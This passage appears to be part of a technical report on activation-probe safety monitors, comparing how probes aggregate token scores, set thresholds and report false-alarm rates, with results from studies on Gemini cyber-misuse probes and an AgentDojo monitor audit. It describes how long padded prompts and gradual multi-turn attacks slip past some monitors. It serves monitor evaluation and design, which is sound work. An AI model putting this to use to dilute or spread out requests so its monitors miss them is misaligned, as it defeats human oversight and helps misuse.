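Training is also difficult because the labels usually describe whole texts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two exchanges that begin with the same harmless passage, but only one later turns harmful. If every token gets the label of its exchange, the shared passage is labelled harmful once and harmless once, and the probe learns to give it a 50% probability of harm. They therefore weight each token's training error by the exponential of its smoothed score. Tokens that already score as harmless then have little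 effect on training, while a confident false detection in a harmless exchange has a large effect.

Smoothing and weighting were tested on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attacks succeeded most often against a probe that used neither. Each change reduced successful attacks on its own, and using both reduced them most.

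### Measured error rates of the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of how these choices affect both error rates. They tested probes for cyber misuse on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They made long harmless prompts by adding code from related public repositories before or after ordinary coding requests. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Long attacks had a harmful request at the beginning, at the end, or just before the last repository.

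They also generated multi-turn conversations. The attacks start out harmless or ambiguous and gradually become malicious. The benign conversations discuss security in a similar way but never become malicious.

| Probe and method | Long ordinary traffic flagged | Benign security conversations flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 0.5% | 8% | 99% | 63% |
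| Linear, moving average then maximum | 13.6% | 75% | 1.7% | 5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0% | 3% | 88% | 36% |
| Attention-trained, maximum | 44% | 70% | 0% | 3% |
| Windowed attention (selected) | 1.2% | 11% | 3.0% | 26% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long texts | 1.2% | 5% | 1.3% | 29% |

The two linear probes differ mainly in how they combine scores, because the moving-average probe is trained with plain averaging and switches to a moving average only after training. Both flagged about 1% of ordinary short requests. On long texts, one flagged 0.5% of ordinary traffic and missed 99% of attacks, while the other flagged 13.6% and missed 1.7%.

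Kramár and colleagues set every threshold on short texts, using the weighted-error rule described earlier, but a threshold that works on short texts can fail on long ones. In the running example, a threshold of 0.86 on the maximum gives an FPR of 1% for 200 tokens, but about 40% for 10,000 tokens and practically 100% for 900,000. A threshold on the average instead misses short attacks in long texts. Even a 200-token attack with the feature at full strength on every token raises the average of a 900,000-token text by only 0.0002, far below the threshold of 0.036.

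A separate threshold for long texts would help the maximum score much more than the average. For texts of 900,000 tokens, a threshold of 1.24 on the maximum would give an FPR of 1%, and the probe would almost never miss a 200-token attack. The average would detect only about 9% of such attacks even with its own new threshold, because the interference from the rest of the text is larger than the signal.

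The example correctly predicts how each probe fails, but it overstates how often false alarms occur. If tokens were independent, the moving-average probe would have flagged nearly all of the long ordinary texts, but it flagged only 13.6%. Either false detections in real text tend to occur together, or ordinary code rarely produces high scores.

The moving-average probe flagged 95% of the multi-turn attacks but also 75% of the benign conversations. Length does not explain these results, and the probe seems to have responded largely to the subject of security. When Kramár and colleagues set a stricter threshold by giving misses less weight, false alarms on long ordinary traffic fell from 13.6% to 4.2%, but the probe still flagged 67% of the benign conversations. Taking the maximum may add to these false alarms, because one suspicious-sounding sentence is enough to flag a whole conversation.

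The selected probe computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. Without any training on long texts, it missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long ordinary traffic. A small neural network transforms each activation before scoring, so the probe is not linear, and comparing it with the linear probes would not separate the effect of the windows from that of the network. A probe that uses the same kind of network but takes an attention-weighted average over the whole text missed 88% of the long attacks, so the windows seem to account for most of the improvement on them.

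(At one point the paper describes the attention-weighted probe as firing too often on long texts. Its results show the reverse: no false alarms on long traffic, and most attacks missed.)

Training on long texts, an alternative to windows, reduced the attention-weighted probe's miss rate on long attacks from 88% to 1.3%, but training took 22 times as much compute. With either approach, the probes still missed more than a quarter of attacks spread over several turns.

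Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The percentages for long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 attacks, although an appendix lists 1,718. If the set has 231, miss rates of 3.0% and 1.7% differ by only three attacks. There appear to be just 61 benign conversations. The moving-average probe flagged 46 of them and the selected probe flagged 7, which is far too large a difference to be chance, but the difference between 11% and 8% is only two conversations.

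The linear probes may also have been poorly tuned. On public datasets, linear probes trained with the same software had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for ordinary logistic regression in earlier work. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings chosen for much larger probes. Better training might lower the linear probes' error rates, but a plain average over 900,000 tokens would still dilute a short attack.

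The main results cover one kind of misuse in one model. The long texts are also artificial, with a short attack surrounded by unrelated code, which is about the worst case for averaging. On the public datasets, where training and test texts were alike, attention-weighted averages did slightly better than versions that used the maximum. A developer whose texts are all of similar length may gain little from windows.

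### Which unit a rate refers to

The most useful unit for measuring false positives is usually the one a false alarm affects. A researcher who labels individual words needs the rate per token. If a flag blocks a whole response, the rate per response matters, and if it suspends a user's account, the rate per user matters. A monitor with an FPR of 1% per request would wrongly flag 63% of harmless users at least once if each sent 100 requests and the errors were independent.

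Confusing a rate per token with a rate per query can make a system look far better or worse than it is. Cunningham and colleagues tested a system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier. They report that it would have refused 0.05% of queries in real use. If 0.05% were a rate per token, the system would interrupt about 22% of harmless 500-token responses. The figure is also not quite an FPR, because it is a share of all queries and some of the refused ones may have been real attacks. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, so the low refusal rate depends heavily on that classifier.

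Sensitivity also needs a stated unit, and sometimes a limit on how late a detection can come. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as stopped if the classifier fires at any point while the model is writing. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed. A flag on the last token counts as a detection, although by then the user may have read everything harmful in the response.

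An agent may make several attempts at a task, each with many tokens. Gao's audit of alarm thresholds treats ten attempts at a task as one case, but Gao also recalculated the results for fewer attempts. With one attempt per task, the text-based AgentDojo monitor detected 5 of 14 positive cases at the 5% limit on false alarms. With ten, it detected 2 of 38, even though Gao set a new threshold for each number of attempts. The threshold has to rise with the number of attempts because harmless behaviour has more chances to produce a high score.

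Grouping attempts by task can also make the same task count towards both sensitivity and the false alarm rate, so the rates cannot be read as if each task were either positive or negative. In the ten-attempt test, the agent carried out the planted instruction in some attempts but not others for 31 of the 82 tasks. An alarm on a harmful attempt counts towards sensitivity, and an alarm on a harmless attempt counts towards that task's false alarm rate.

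Published papers don't always state the unit next to the rate, but you can usually work it out from the denominator. Kramár and colleagues list 812 long benign prompts in their test set, and their rate of 13.6% corresponds to 110 of them, so the rate must be per prompt. A formula for combining token scores before applying the threshold is another sign that the rate is per text. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* reports a sensitivity of 43% at an FPR of 1%, and both rates are per conversation because the probe gives each conversation a single score. If labels mark individual words and the test set has far more examples than texts, the rate is probably per token.

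Even a rate that is clearly per text applies only to texts about as long as those used to measure it. A developer who expects short questions and very long documents needs a separate rate for each, because an overall rate could hide the probe's failure on one of them.
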